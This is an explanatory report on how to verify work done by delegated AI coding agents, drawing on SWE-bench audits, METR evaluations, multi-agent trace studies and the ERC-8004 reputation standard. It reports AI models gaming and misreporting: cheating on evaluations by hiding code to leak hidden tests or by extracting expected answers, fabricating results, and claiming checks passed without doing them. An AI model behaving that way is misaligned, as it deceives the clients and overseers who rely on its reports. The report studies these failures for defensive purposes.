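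OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. In February 2026 it reported that 59.4% of them had serious faults in the tests or the problem description. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct patch didn't need. One problem was to make a tool show the types of a program's variables in its diagrams. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the bug report, so a correct patch that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the problem description. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a patch that had fixed three.

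The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of all 500. Epoch AI, a research organization that evaluates models on the benchmark, had earlier been confident that only 5% to 10% were flawed, but it now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The true share could be higher than 16%, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems. OpenAI also chose problems that o3 kept failing, so it was likely to find tests that reject good patches but unlikely to find tests that accept bad ones, because a model passes those easily.

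The audit also found that models had been trained on some of SWE-bench's bug reports and patches, which are public. OpenAI tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for certain tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the problem description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from a later version of the software. A competent model that hasn't seen the answer can therefore fail an unfair test that a model trained on the answer passes.

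OpenAI had recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). In a separate review of the flagged tasks, five engineers examined each one and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%).

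If the engineers are right, only 65.9% of the tasks are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed many broken ones. Some of those passes may be undeserved, because one fault OpenAI looked for was tests that check too little and accept incomplete patches. The engineers named this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the review led by AI agents found it in only 4.1%. For a company that relies on test results, this disagreement is more worrying than the argument over function names, because it suggests that the agents missed many of the tests that let bad work through.

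### Would the project accept the patch?

METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, who decide which patches their projects accept, from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without being told who or what had written them. For each patch that had passed the tests, they decided whether they would merge it into the project's main code.

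Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also showed them 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of these, so METR divides each model's merge rate by 68%. For example, a model with 34% of its patches merged scores 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored 24.2 percentage points lower with maintainers than with automated tests, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

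Maintainers rejected some of these patches because the code was untidy or didn't follow the project's conventions, which the company might not care about as long as its invoices are right. But they rejected others because the patches broke other parts of the software or didn't fix the reported fault, problems the tests had missed. METR also points out that the agents had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and try again, so the result doesn't show that agents can't write acceptable patches.

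METR found little sign that the tests reject good patches. It had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a good patch in only one of the 27. OpenAI's 59.4% comes from problems that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. METR's sample was also small and not random.

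METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) looked at less polished work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of the patches and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but one of those four still got the main function wrong. METR estimated that the passing patches would need another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole task. With only four passing patches reviewed, these figures are rough, and the later study is much stronger evidence.

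### A score that depends on how cheating counts

The agents discussed so far mostly tried to solve the problem. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how test results change when a model looks for a way to pass without solving it.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which METR uses to measure models. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This length depends heavily on who judges success. In the study with maintainers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when scored by the tests and about 8 minutes when scored by the maintainers, although METR warns that SWE-bench covers too narrow a range of task lengths for precise estimates.

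GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In some cases the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

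| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The first row may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. The last row counts work that the model didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval becomes very wide. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. In November 2026 it published an update with much longer tasks, which should help measure long horizons but won't by itself stop a model from cheating.

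METR could choose how to count the cheating because it had looked for it and had access to the model's raw reasoning. A client that saw only which tests had passed would unknowingly count cheating as success, as in the bottom row of the table.

### Specification gaming

Researchers call this behaviour specification gaming, which means meeting the stated test of success without doing what the test was meant to measure. B could do it by adding A's forty sample invoices and their correct totals to the software. The program would then pass every test by looking up those totals, but it would still overcharge everyone else.

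Most of the patches that METR's maintainers rejected were probably honest attempts with flaws the tests didn't cover. Gaming is harder to guard against than such mistakes because the agent searches for gaps in the tests. Ordinary bugs land in untested parts of the program by chance, so adding tests steadily reduces the number that get through, but an agent that can read the tests can tailor its code to the new ones as well.

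METR warned in 2025 that training models to improve their automated test scores might encourage them to exploit the scoring. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-5.6 documentation that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. METR believes that the wording of a task and the prompts around it can change how often a model cheats, so the rate it observed may not apply to B's repair.

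Repeated attempts can have a similar effect without any cheating. Suppose that B can't solve a problem, and that each wrong patch has a 20% chance of passing. If B can submit five different patches and the results are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

A would see one patch that passed and might never hear about the other four.

### How much of the accepted work is correct?

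A can estimate what a pass is worth from three numbers. Let p be the share of B's patches that are correct, s the chance that a correct patch passes, and f the chance that a wrong patch passes. Suppose B writes 1,000 patches with p = 0.7, s = 0.95 and f = 0.2. Of the 700 correct patches, 665 pass. Of the 300 wrong ones, 60 pass. A accepts 725 patches, of which 665 are correct, or about 92%. In general, the share of accepted work that is correct is

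ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

If the task is harder and only 30% of B's patches are correct, 285 correct patches and 140 wrong ones pass the same tests, and the share drops to 67%. So "all tests passed" means less on a difficult task, which is where A would most like to rely on it. The table shows how the share changes with f when s stays at 0.95:

| Chance that a wrong patch passes (f) | Correct share if p = 0.7 | Correct share if p = 0.3 |
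|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 45% |

Raising s makes much less difference. If the tests never rejected a correct patch, the 67% would rise only to 68%. Most of the faults in OpenAI's first audit lower s, so they distort benchmark scores and are unfair to good agents, but they make an accepted patch only slightly less trustworthy. Tests that check too little raise f and cause most of the harm to a client.

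These values of s and f are illustrations, and f can be much higher than 0.2. METR's maintainers judged that only about half of the accepted patches deserved to be merged. If 40% of all patches deserve to be merged and s is 0.95, f would have to be about 0.63 to produce that result. Deserving to be merged is a stricter standard than an invoice being correct, but the estimate gives some idea of how much ordinary tests leave unchecked.

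### Errors along a chain

Now suppose B splits the repair into five steps, gives each to a different agent, and accepts each result on tests that leave 92% of accepted work correct. The repair works only if all five steps are right. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance of that is

0.917⁵ ≈ 65%.

At 67% per step it would be 14%. Every handover in such a chain could truthfully report that its tests had passed.

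Errors in a real chain are rarely independent. If all five agents run on the same model and misread "discounted price" in the same way, their mistakes fall on the same repairs, so more repairs are entirely correct than if the errors were independent. In the extreme case, where the five steps are always right or wrong together, 92% of repairs would work.

The same correlation is harmful when agents check one another's work. Five independent sets of tests, each with a 20% chance of passing a wrong patch, would together pass about one wrong patch in 3,000 (0.2⁵). If all five miss the same wrong patches, they pass one in five, as a single set would.

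A can also test the whole repair once it is finished, much as the receiving computer in Saltzer and colleagues' example checked the entire file after it arrived. If this final test has the same s and f as the earlier tests, and its blind spots are unrelated to theirs, it would raise the share of accepted repairs that work from 65% to about 90%.

### Better tests and their limits

A can hide some of its tests from B by giving it ten of the forty invoices and keeping thirty back. Code that only returns memorized totals for the ten would then fail on the other thirty. This works only if B can't get at the hidden invoices. GPT-5.6 Sol got at material that its evaluators had meant to hide, and in METR's 2025 comparison, some agents found the human developer's solution on the project's public website, so METR had to discard those runs. A should therefore run the hidden tests on its own machine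 after B has delivered the code. Telling B which hidden test failed reveals part of the answer, so A needs new invoices for later attempts.

Hidden tests can also be unfair, as the `get_annotation` case shows. A can avoid this by telling B every rule that the sample invoices test, while keeping the invoices themselves hidden.

If B writes both the repair and the tests, any misreading of the specification will affect both. Someone else should write the tests, working from the specification and not from B's code. With p = 0.3, for example, adding a second, independent set of tests with the same s and f raises the share of accepted patches that are correct from 67% to 91%, but it also rejects about 10% of correct patches instead of 5%.

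A separate author doesn't guarantee good tests. Human developers wrote SWE-bench's tests, but passing them still required matching details of the developers' own solutions. Another agent may also write poor tests. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included a task in which models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Writing tests for an invoice is much easier than designing AI evaluations, but it also requires judgment about what could go wrong.

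With **property-based testing**, A can state rules that must hold for every invoice and have a program test the repair on thousands of generated invoices. For example, the repair must leave invoices without a discount unchanged, and a bigger discount must never increase the tax. B has no fixed list of invoices to memorize, and A doesn't have to work out each total by hand.

Random tests can still miss rare faults. Testing 300 random invoices has a 95% chance of revealing a fault that affects 1% of the invented invoices, but only a 26% chance if the fault affects one in 1,000. If the program never invents an invoice with two discounts, it will miss B's mistake in handling them. Bad code can also pass when the rules are too weak. Software that charged the right tax on undiscounted invoices and no tax on discounted ones would satisfy both of the rules above. A machine-checked proof can cover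 every possible invoice, but it also depends on having the right rule.

Human reviewers can notice faults that automated tests miss, but reading every patch would use up much of the time that delegation saves. A firm that receives hundreds of patches could have an engineer review a random sample. If all 30 patches in a sample are sound, the firm can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in ten of the whole batch is faulty. Agents would also have less to gain from gaming the tests, because they could not tell in advance which patches someone would read.

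Reviewing a sample of accepted patches measures their quality more than it improves it. If 8% of accepted patches are faulty and an engineer reviews one in ten, catching every fault in that sample, more than 7% are still faulty afterwards. Engineers also disagree with each other. In METR's study, maintainers rejected almost a third of the patches that their own projects had already accepted. Language models can judge patches more cheaply, provided their judgments have been compared with people's.

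The company in the invoicing example has only one repair to check, so it can't sample from a batch. It could pay an engineer to read the whole patch, which may take less than an hour if B kept the changes small. It could also have the engineer run last month's real invoices through the old and new software and read every invoice whose total changed.

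## What execution traces of multi-agent failures show

An engineer who reads every changed invoice may find that those with two discounts are still wrong. To learn whether B misread the rule or C skipped a test, the engineer needs the execution trace, the record of the agents' messages, tool calls and intermediate results.

### What a trace contains

Tracing software divides a run into steps, usually called spans. Each step has its own identifier, a start and end time, the identifier of the step that triggered it (its parent), and an identifier for the whole run. With a language-model agent, a step can also hold the text the model received, the text it wrote, and what a tool returned. A shortened trace of the invoicing repair might look like this:

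| Step | Parent | Agent | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A | Sends B the specification |
| 2 | 1 | B | Edits the tax calculation |
| 3 | 1 | B | Asks C to test the code |
| 4 | 3 | C | Runs 12 tests, all of which pass |
| 5 | 1 | B | Edits the tax calculation again |
| 6 | 1 | B | Reports "done, all tests passed" |

The parent column links C's tests to B's request. The order of the steps shows that B changed the code after the tests and didn't repeat them, so nobody tested the version that A received.

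This works only if each request carries the identifiers. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many monitoring tools share, defines how to record the steps. The World Wide Web Consortium's Trace Context standard defines a header for passing the identifiers of the run and the parent step from one system to the next. If C's operator ignores the header, C's steps get a different run identifier, and the engineer has to match them to B's by time and content. Developers who use A2A already complain about such scattered records.

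Even traces collected for research can have gaps. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) reanalyses a published set of 1,642 traces, but leaves out the 597 from a framework called AG2. In 95% of cases, the saved AG2 files didn't show where one agent stopped and another took over.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

That set comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which examines seven open-source multi-agent systems. One of them, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents in different roles designing, writing and testing a program.

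The researchers began without a list of failures. They read more than 150 traces, noted what went wrong in each, and grouped the notes until further traces added nothing new. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines, and each annotator spent more than 20 hours on this stage. They identified 14 kinds of failure.

Three annotators then tested whether different people would apply the list in the same way. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

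κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each find a certain failure in 20% of traces. If they marked traces at random, they would agree in 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of cases. A kappa of 0 therefore corresponds to 68% agreement here, and a kappa of 1 to 100%. The annotators started at 0.24, which would be 76% agreement in this example. After three rounds of rewriting the definitions, they reached 0.88, or about 96%. They tested this on only 15 traces, but the improvement shows how much diagnosing a failure depends on careful definitions.

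The 14 failures fall into three groups:

| Group | Examples | Share of all failures found | Share of traces with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | Disobeying the task, repeating steps, not knowing when to stop | 44.2% | 58.1% |
| Misalignment between agents | Withholding information, ignoring another agent, not asking for clarification | 32.3% | 53.3% |
| Verification | Stopping too early, checking incompletely or incorrectly | 23.5% | 55.2% |

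The first column comes from the October 2025 revision by Cemri and colleagues. An earlier version, based on about 200 traces, gave similar shares of 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%. The second column, from *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, shows that more than half of the traces contained a missing, premature or faulty check, which makes verification failures about as widespread as the other two groups. Verification has the smallest share in the first column partly because its group contains only three of the 14 kinds of failure.

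Neither column shows what caused a run to fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list to agents that investigate faults and, with Gemini 3 Flash, found repeated steps in 71% of successful traces and 59% of failed ones. Some repetition is probably normal in an investigation, so trying to eliminate it might make the agents worse.

One trace that Cemri and colleagues reproduce shows how a small omission can make a run fail. A supervising agent coordinates several others, each of which operates one app. It asks the phone agent to log in with an email address as the username. The phone agent reads in the app's documentation that the username should be a phone number, but tries the email address anyway without telling the supervisor. The login fails, and the supervisor doesn't ask what the username should look like. After several more attempts, the supervisor marks the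 task as failed.

The trace shows that the phone agent had found the solution and that one sentence to the supervisor would probably have prevented the failure. A check of the outcome would have revealed only that the task failed. Blame is hard to assign because the phone agent withheld the information and the supervisor never asked for it.

Cemri and colleagues also tried to prevent failures by redesigning ChatDev so that programs go through repeated review. Its success rate on 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 40.6%, or from eight working programs to 13. A difference that small could be partly luck, and 19 programs still failed.

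They conclude that simple fixes aren't enough and suspect that better models won't be either, because even organizations of capable people fail when they are badly structured. They could not test this because their failure rates came from GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are now old models.

### When the agents serve different principals

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, October 2026) reports on more than 2,500 runs with newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had its own principal, documents and logins, and worked in a sealed environment. A directory listed the other agents, and a central hub carried all messages between them. This setup is much closer to the invoicing repair than ChatDev's single simulated company is.

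Agents often failed to contact one another. In the legal scenarios, a lead agent had to write a document using files that other agents held. If the task stated who had a missing file, the lead usually asked for it. Otherwise, it often wrote the document without asking anyone. In one antitrust case, the lead listed an expert's report as "not provided" although it had never contacted the agent in its directory that had the report. The principal would think the report was missing from the case and would not know that the lead had failed to ask for it.

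Agents also accepted each other's claims without checking them. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. One lead agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of them. Elsewhere, an agent claimed it had no web access because its browser tool was switched off, and the others believed it and stopped trying, although it could have fetched pages with a script.

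The only effective checks were those the scenarios enforced, such as a program that compared two sets of numbers and could not continue until they matched. So if the company wants A to rerun C's tests, it should build the rerun into A's software rather than rely on A to think of it.

"No run" may be too strong, because AI agents did much of the sorting and could have missed a rare exception. Shekkizhar and colleagues also claim only to show which failures occur, not how often. Still, the result held with every model they tried, which supports the view that better models alone won't solve the verification problem.

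Their traces also exposed failures that outcome checks missed. In one negotiation over a service outage, both agents filed the same $24,000 settlement, which passed all ten checks. But the vendor's agent had revealed the confidential cause of the outage during the talks, and it scored 4 out of 10 for conduct. Its principal would not have learned of the leak from the settlement.

### Which agent made the mistake, and when?

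To demand a correction from the right firm, the company has to know whose mistake ruined the repair. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could tell from a trace which agent caused a failure.

They define a decisive error as a step that, if someone corrected it, would turn the failed run into a success. In symbols, let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the same run with agent i's action at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The error is decisive if

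Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0.

If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause. Suppose B misreads the tax rule at step 2, and C does not test invoices with two discounts at step 4. Correcting either mistake could have saved the repair, but by this definition B alone is responsible. This helps with debugging, because engineers usually want to fix the first thing that went wrong. However, the definition is poorly suited to dividing liability, since the company included C specifically to catch B's mistakes.

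The researchers collected 184 failures from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems for particular questions, and Microsoft designed the other, a five-agent system called Magentic-One, by hand. Three experts identified the decisive errors. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers and settled these by discussion.

GPT-4o then looked for the same errors in three ways. It read the whole trace at once, or it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or it repeatedly chose the half of the trace that seemed to contain the error. The table gives the results when the model didn't know the right answer to the original question, which is the usual situation with delegated work:

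| Method | Right agent, assembled teams | Right step, assembled teams | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole trace at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| One step at a time | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

Reading the whole trace helped the model identify which agent caused the failure, probably because it could compare the agents' behaviour. But on the assembled teams, all three methods were worse than random guessing at finding the step responsible. Zhang and colleagues state that every method beats the random baseline, which is true of their averages for identifying the agent but not of every row in the table. Random guessing is also an easy baseline to beat. In Magentic-One, the web-browsing agent caused more failures than any other,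 so always choosing it would have been more accurate than guessing.

The model's highest accuracy at finding the step was 25.5%, when it read one step at a time and was given the right answer. On the longest traces, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the exact step. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which reason at length before they answer, did not consistently improve the results.

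These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current model would achieve. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes two later methods. A2P guides a model through what would have happened if a step had been different. AgenTracer is a small model trained partly on runs in which researchers had planted a fault. The researchers know where the fault is in these runs, but planted faults may be easier to recognize than natural ones. The paper criticizes most of these methods for looking only at the trace and ignoring how the agents were connected, such as whether C could have contacted A directly.

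It is easier to identify the agent that causes the most failures across many runs than the one responsible for a single failure. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause of failure, though they were often wrong about individual runs. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) argues that a fixed team of agents tends to fail in a limited number of recurring ways, so its operator can learn from past cases. Evidence from many runs is much more useful to B's firm, which repairs software every day, than to the company, which has one faulty repair and wants to know who should pay for it.

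### Language models as judges

Few people will read a 15,000-line trace to check a $500 repair, so developers increasingly use a language model as the judge. The model receives the trace, or only the result, together with written criteria. For each criterion, it answers a question such as "Did the agent test the final version of the code?" and may have to quote the steps that support its answer.

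Cemri and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 label traces using their list of failures, then compared its labels with their experts' labels. The kappa was 0.77, and an annotation cost $1.80 on average. In the earlier example of a failure that appears in 20% of traces, a kappa of 0.77 corresponds to about 93% agreement. At that rate, labeling 14 kinds of failure would still produce about one disagreement per trace. An operator can use a judge of this quality to see which problems are common, but a single label isn't reliable enough for the company to refuse payment.

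Judges also disagree with one another. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing multi-agent systems, gave several models the same final answers along with the correct ones, and the models sometimes named different causes for the same failure. It also found that failed runs often end without an error message, so software that checks only for errors would never send those runs to a judge.

An AI judge can agree with people much less when it has to notice something missing. In OpenAI's July 2026 audit, for example, engineers flagged weak tests more often than AI agents did. More specific instructions can help, as they did with Yang and colleagues' detector.

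Judges have well-known biases. When they compare two answers, they may favour one because of its position, so a careful evaluator runs the comparison twice with the order swapped. They may also favour longer answers and text that resembles their own. A scoring method can reward length even when the judge is unbiased. In the legal scenarios of Shekkizhar and colleagues, longer documents scored higher because they covered more of the criteria, whether or not the lead agent had consulted anyone.

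A judge from the worker's own model family may share the worker's errors as well as its style, because such models have often learned from similar data and methods. Suppose a judge reviews 100 wrong repairs and catches 80% of them, whatever the mistake, so 20 get through. Now suppose that half of the wrong repairs come from misreadings the judge shares and therefore never catches. If it still catches 80% of the other 50, it lets through 10 of those plus the 50 it can't catch, for a total of 60. Testing the judge on mistakes invented by people might not reveal this difference, because people's mistakes are less likely to match the judge's.

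A judge from another developer should reduce this problem, although models from different developers are trained on much of the same public text. A program that recalculates the tax would be better. The company could then use the judge only for checks that a program can't do, such as determining whether B ignored a warning from C.

### Who pays for a trace and who may read it

Reading traces takes people a long time. Zhang and colleagues' three experts spent 84 hours on 184 failures, about 27 minutes each. Models are cheaper, but more accurate answers take more tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Reading a Magentic-One trace in one go took about 17,000 tokens and found the right step 4.4% of the time. Combining two methods took about 149,000 tokens and raised this to 12.3%. The company could avoid most of the expense by checking the finished invoices first and asking for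 the trace only if something is wrong. But it would then miss cases like the vendor's leak, where the conduct was wrong even though the result was fine.

Privacy is a bigger obstacle. A full trace of the repair could contain customer names, passwords and the firm's methods. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents often pasted whole files into messages when the other side needed only one fact, and that buyers' agents revealed their spending rules to sellers. Anyone who stores or judges the trace can read these disclosures. B's operator can remove personal data before sharing the trace, but removing too much may delete the evidence the company wanted.

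Because A2A allows opaque execution, B's firm also doesn't have to share its trace. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that this opacity makes it harder to find faults, verify work and decide who is liable. They expect commercial use to require more detailed records than the protocol guarantees. Researchers face the same barrier. Cemri and colleagues left out the commercial agent Manus because they could not get its full traces.

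A and B's firm could agree on a limited trace. For each test run, the firm would disclose the version of the code, the tests and their results, but keep its instructions to B and B's written reasoning private. This would still show that B edited the code after step 4. The company would learn less about why B did it, but OpenAI reported in September 2026 that written reasoning had become a less dependable guide to the behaviour of its newest model.

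### Is the worker's own trace evidence?

How strong a record is as evidence depends on what wrote it. An entry that agent B's language model writes is only another report by B. If a conventional program runs the tests and records the result in a file B can't edit, the record is good evidence about B. It is weaker evidence about B's firm, which controls the program and could falsify the record before signing and sharing it.

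Records kept by someone else are stronger evidence. Shekkizhar and colleagues could tell that "not provided" was false because they controlled the hub and could see what every agent's environment contained. They point out that an outsider who sees only the messages can't distinguish this kind of mistake from deliberate deception. Even their records had gaps, which sometimes made an honest agent appear to have invented something. C may therefore have run its tests even if the records don't show them, so a missing entry is a reason to ask C's operator.

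How much A should trust an entry also depends on its content. An entry that shows B editing the code after the tests is believable even in the firm's own trace, because the firm had no reason to invent it. An entry that shows 12 passed tests helps the firm, so A should look for support elsewhere. C's operator may have a matching record with the same run identifier, which is stronger evidence if the operator is independent of B's firm. A can also run the 12 tests on the delivered code. If they all pass, A no longer needs C's record to confirm that this version passes, and if any fail, the trace can help the engineer find out why.

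## ERC-8004: attesting that a computation ran as claimed

C's operator may depend on B's firm for business, so matching records from the two might not settle whether C ran the tests. A would prefer an attestation from someone else. An attestation is a signed statement, which others can check, that a certain program ran or event took place. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for recording attestations on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of independent computers copy and update under shared rules, so no single company can quietly change an old entry. It also runs small programs called smart contracts.

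De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) presented the first draft of *ERC-8004* in August 2025 as an addition to A2A, which in their view assumed that agents already trusted each other. They wanted agents to match the strength of a check to the value at risk, for tasks ranging from ordering a pizza to making a medical diagnosis.

### Three registries

The standard defines three smart contracts, each of which keeps a public list.

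The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that links to a file with the agent's name, description and addresses, including the address of its A2A Agent Card. The security notes in a later draft from Ethereum acknowledge that the registry can show which file belongs to an agent, but not that the advertised capabilities work.

The reputation registry holds ratings. After the repair, A can post a number, two labels for what the number measures, and a link to a longer review that may name the A2A task and include proof of payment. A can withdraw the rating later, but the entry stays visible. B's firm can attach a reply, for example to show that it gave a refund.

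The later draft limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required a client to have the agent's signed permission before rating it. The version now in use has neither rule, so anyone except the agent's owner and operators can give it almost any score. B's firm can no longer stop an unhappy client from rating it by withholding permission, but a stranger can now review a repair that never took place.

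The validation registry is meant for checking finished work. B's firm names a validator and posts a link to everything the validator needs, including the inputs and outputs, along with a hash that makes any later change to the contents detectable. The validator answers with a number from 0 to 100 and may link to its evidence. Kang and Diponegoro describe these answers as validators' unilateral judgments.

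Only the worker agent's side can request validation, so B's firm chooses who checks B's work. A would learn very little from an average score of 100 if B's firm picked the validators. A should name an acceptable validator in the terms of the task before B starts. Whoever reruns the tests has to see the invoicing code, so A should ask the company before naming one.

### Who has registered

The identity and reputation registries run on more than twenty networks, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Uttam Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy. The standard is still a draft. The official release on these networks excludes the validation registry, which the project withdrew to rework with specialists in trusted hardware. Anyone who wants work validated today has to arrange it with a particular provider, such as EigenCloud.

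*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected every registration and rating on three networks from the launch on 29 January 2026 to 13 May. It counted 173,473 registered agents: 32,343 on Ethereum itself, 90,145 on BNB Smart Chain and 50,985 on Base. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service, which is about 12,000 agents, or 7% of the total. On Ethereum, 53% of the tokens had never linked to a file.

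Many of the rest are copies. About 98,700 agents had a usable description, but they shared only 14,530 different texts. Two thirds of the agents advertised trading or other financial services. Developer tools made up 2% on Base and less than 0.1% on the other two networks, so a company looking for an agent to repair invoicing software would find few candidates.

*Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), a survey updated after the launch, identifies two patterns behind inflated registration counts: a few addresses that each register dozens of agents, and large numbers of single-use addresses that register one agent each. A cap on registrations per address would stop only the first pattern. Bulk registration can also be legitimate. Xiong and colleagues traced 6,975 tokens on Base to a platform called Nookplot, which had transferred nearly all of them to different addresses.

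### Buying and faking a reputation

An agent's owner can transfer its token like any other token on Ethereum, and the agent's ratings go with it. A firm with no experience of tax software could buy the identity of an agent with a hundred satisfied clients. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economics paper, distinguishes protocol identity from economic identity and finds that ERC-8004 provides only protocol identity. Roughly, A can tell that it is dealing with the same token as earlier clients did, but not that the same business runs the agent. A firm with bad ratings can also abandon its token and register a new one.

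An agent's rating history can mislead even if the ratings are honest and the agent has never been sold. As Singh notes, a model update can change an agent's behaviour overnight, so ratings from before the update may no longer describe how it behaves.

Faking ratings is cheaper than buying them. The contract offers a simple average and accepts almost any number. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating can move the average to any target t if its value is

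(n + 1)t − nm.

Suppose B has ten ratings that average 60 and its firm wants 90. A single rating of 11 × 90 − 10 × 60 = 390 is enough. A marketplace could ignore anything above 100, but the firm could then post perfect scores until the average reached 90. The number it needs is

n(t − m) / (100 − t) = 10 × 30 / 10 = 30.

The median cost of posting a rating on Base was $0.0027, so thirty of them would cost about 8 cents. The contract stops the firm from rating its own agent, but the firm can get around this by opening another wallet. Most agents have so few real ratings that fewer than thirty fake ones would be enough. Xiong and colleagues calculated that one perfect score would lift the median agent past 90 on all three networks.

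They also looked for signs of this by tracing where each reviewer's wallet got its first money. They counted reviewers with the same source as a coordinated group.

| Network | Ratings | Reviewers flagged as coordinated | Rated agents left with no ratings after removing those reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 3,058 | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 29,444 | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 122,798 | 90.6% | 86.8% |

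These shares may be too high, because genuine clients would also share a source of money if a platform gave every new user a few cents to get started. However, the largest groups reused the same scores and labels across many agents, which genuine clients would be unlikely to do. The groups' motives are less clear. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, so self-promotion can't explain all the flagged ratings.

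Very little money was at stake. Among the agents that Xiong and colleagues could match to payments on Base, the median had received 70 cents. Firms would have a much stronger reason to cheat in a market for $500 repairs.

A can protect itself by counting only ratings from clients it knows. It can also use the median instead of the average, so the firm would need about as many fake ratings as there are real ones. Requiring proof of payment would currently exclude nearly all ratings, since at least 98.7% of those on each network had neither a payment nor a task attached. The firm could also get around this requirement by hiring its own agent through a second wallet, losing only the fees.

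*Tempting the Agent* treats validation as a complement to reputation, because it can make cheating harder, easier to detect or more expensive.

### What a validator has to show

Suppose B's firm wants to prove that the repair passed its tests. The claim has the form

y = P(x).

P is the test program. The input x is the repaired code together with the forty sample invoices and their correct totals, and the output y is "all forty correct". The validator has to show that P produced y when run on x. A then hashes the code it received and compares the hash with the one in the claim. If B edited the code after the tests, the hashes will differ.

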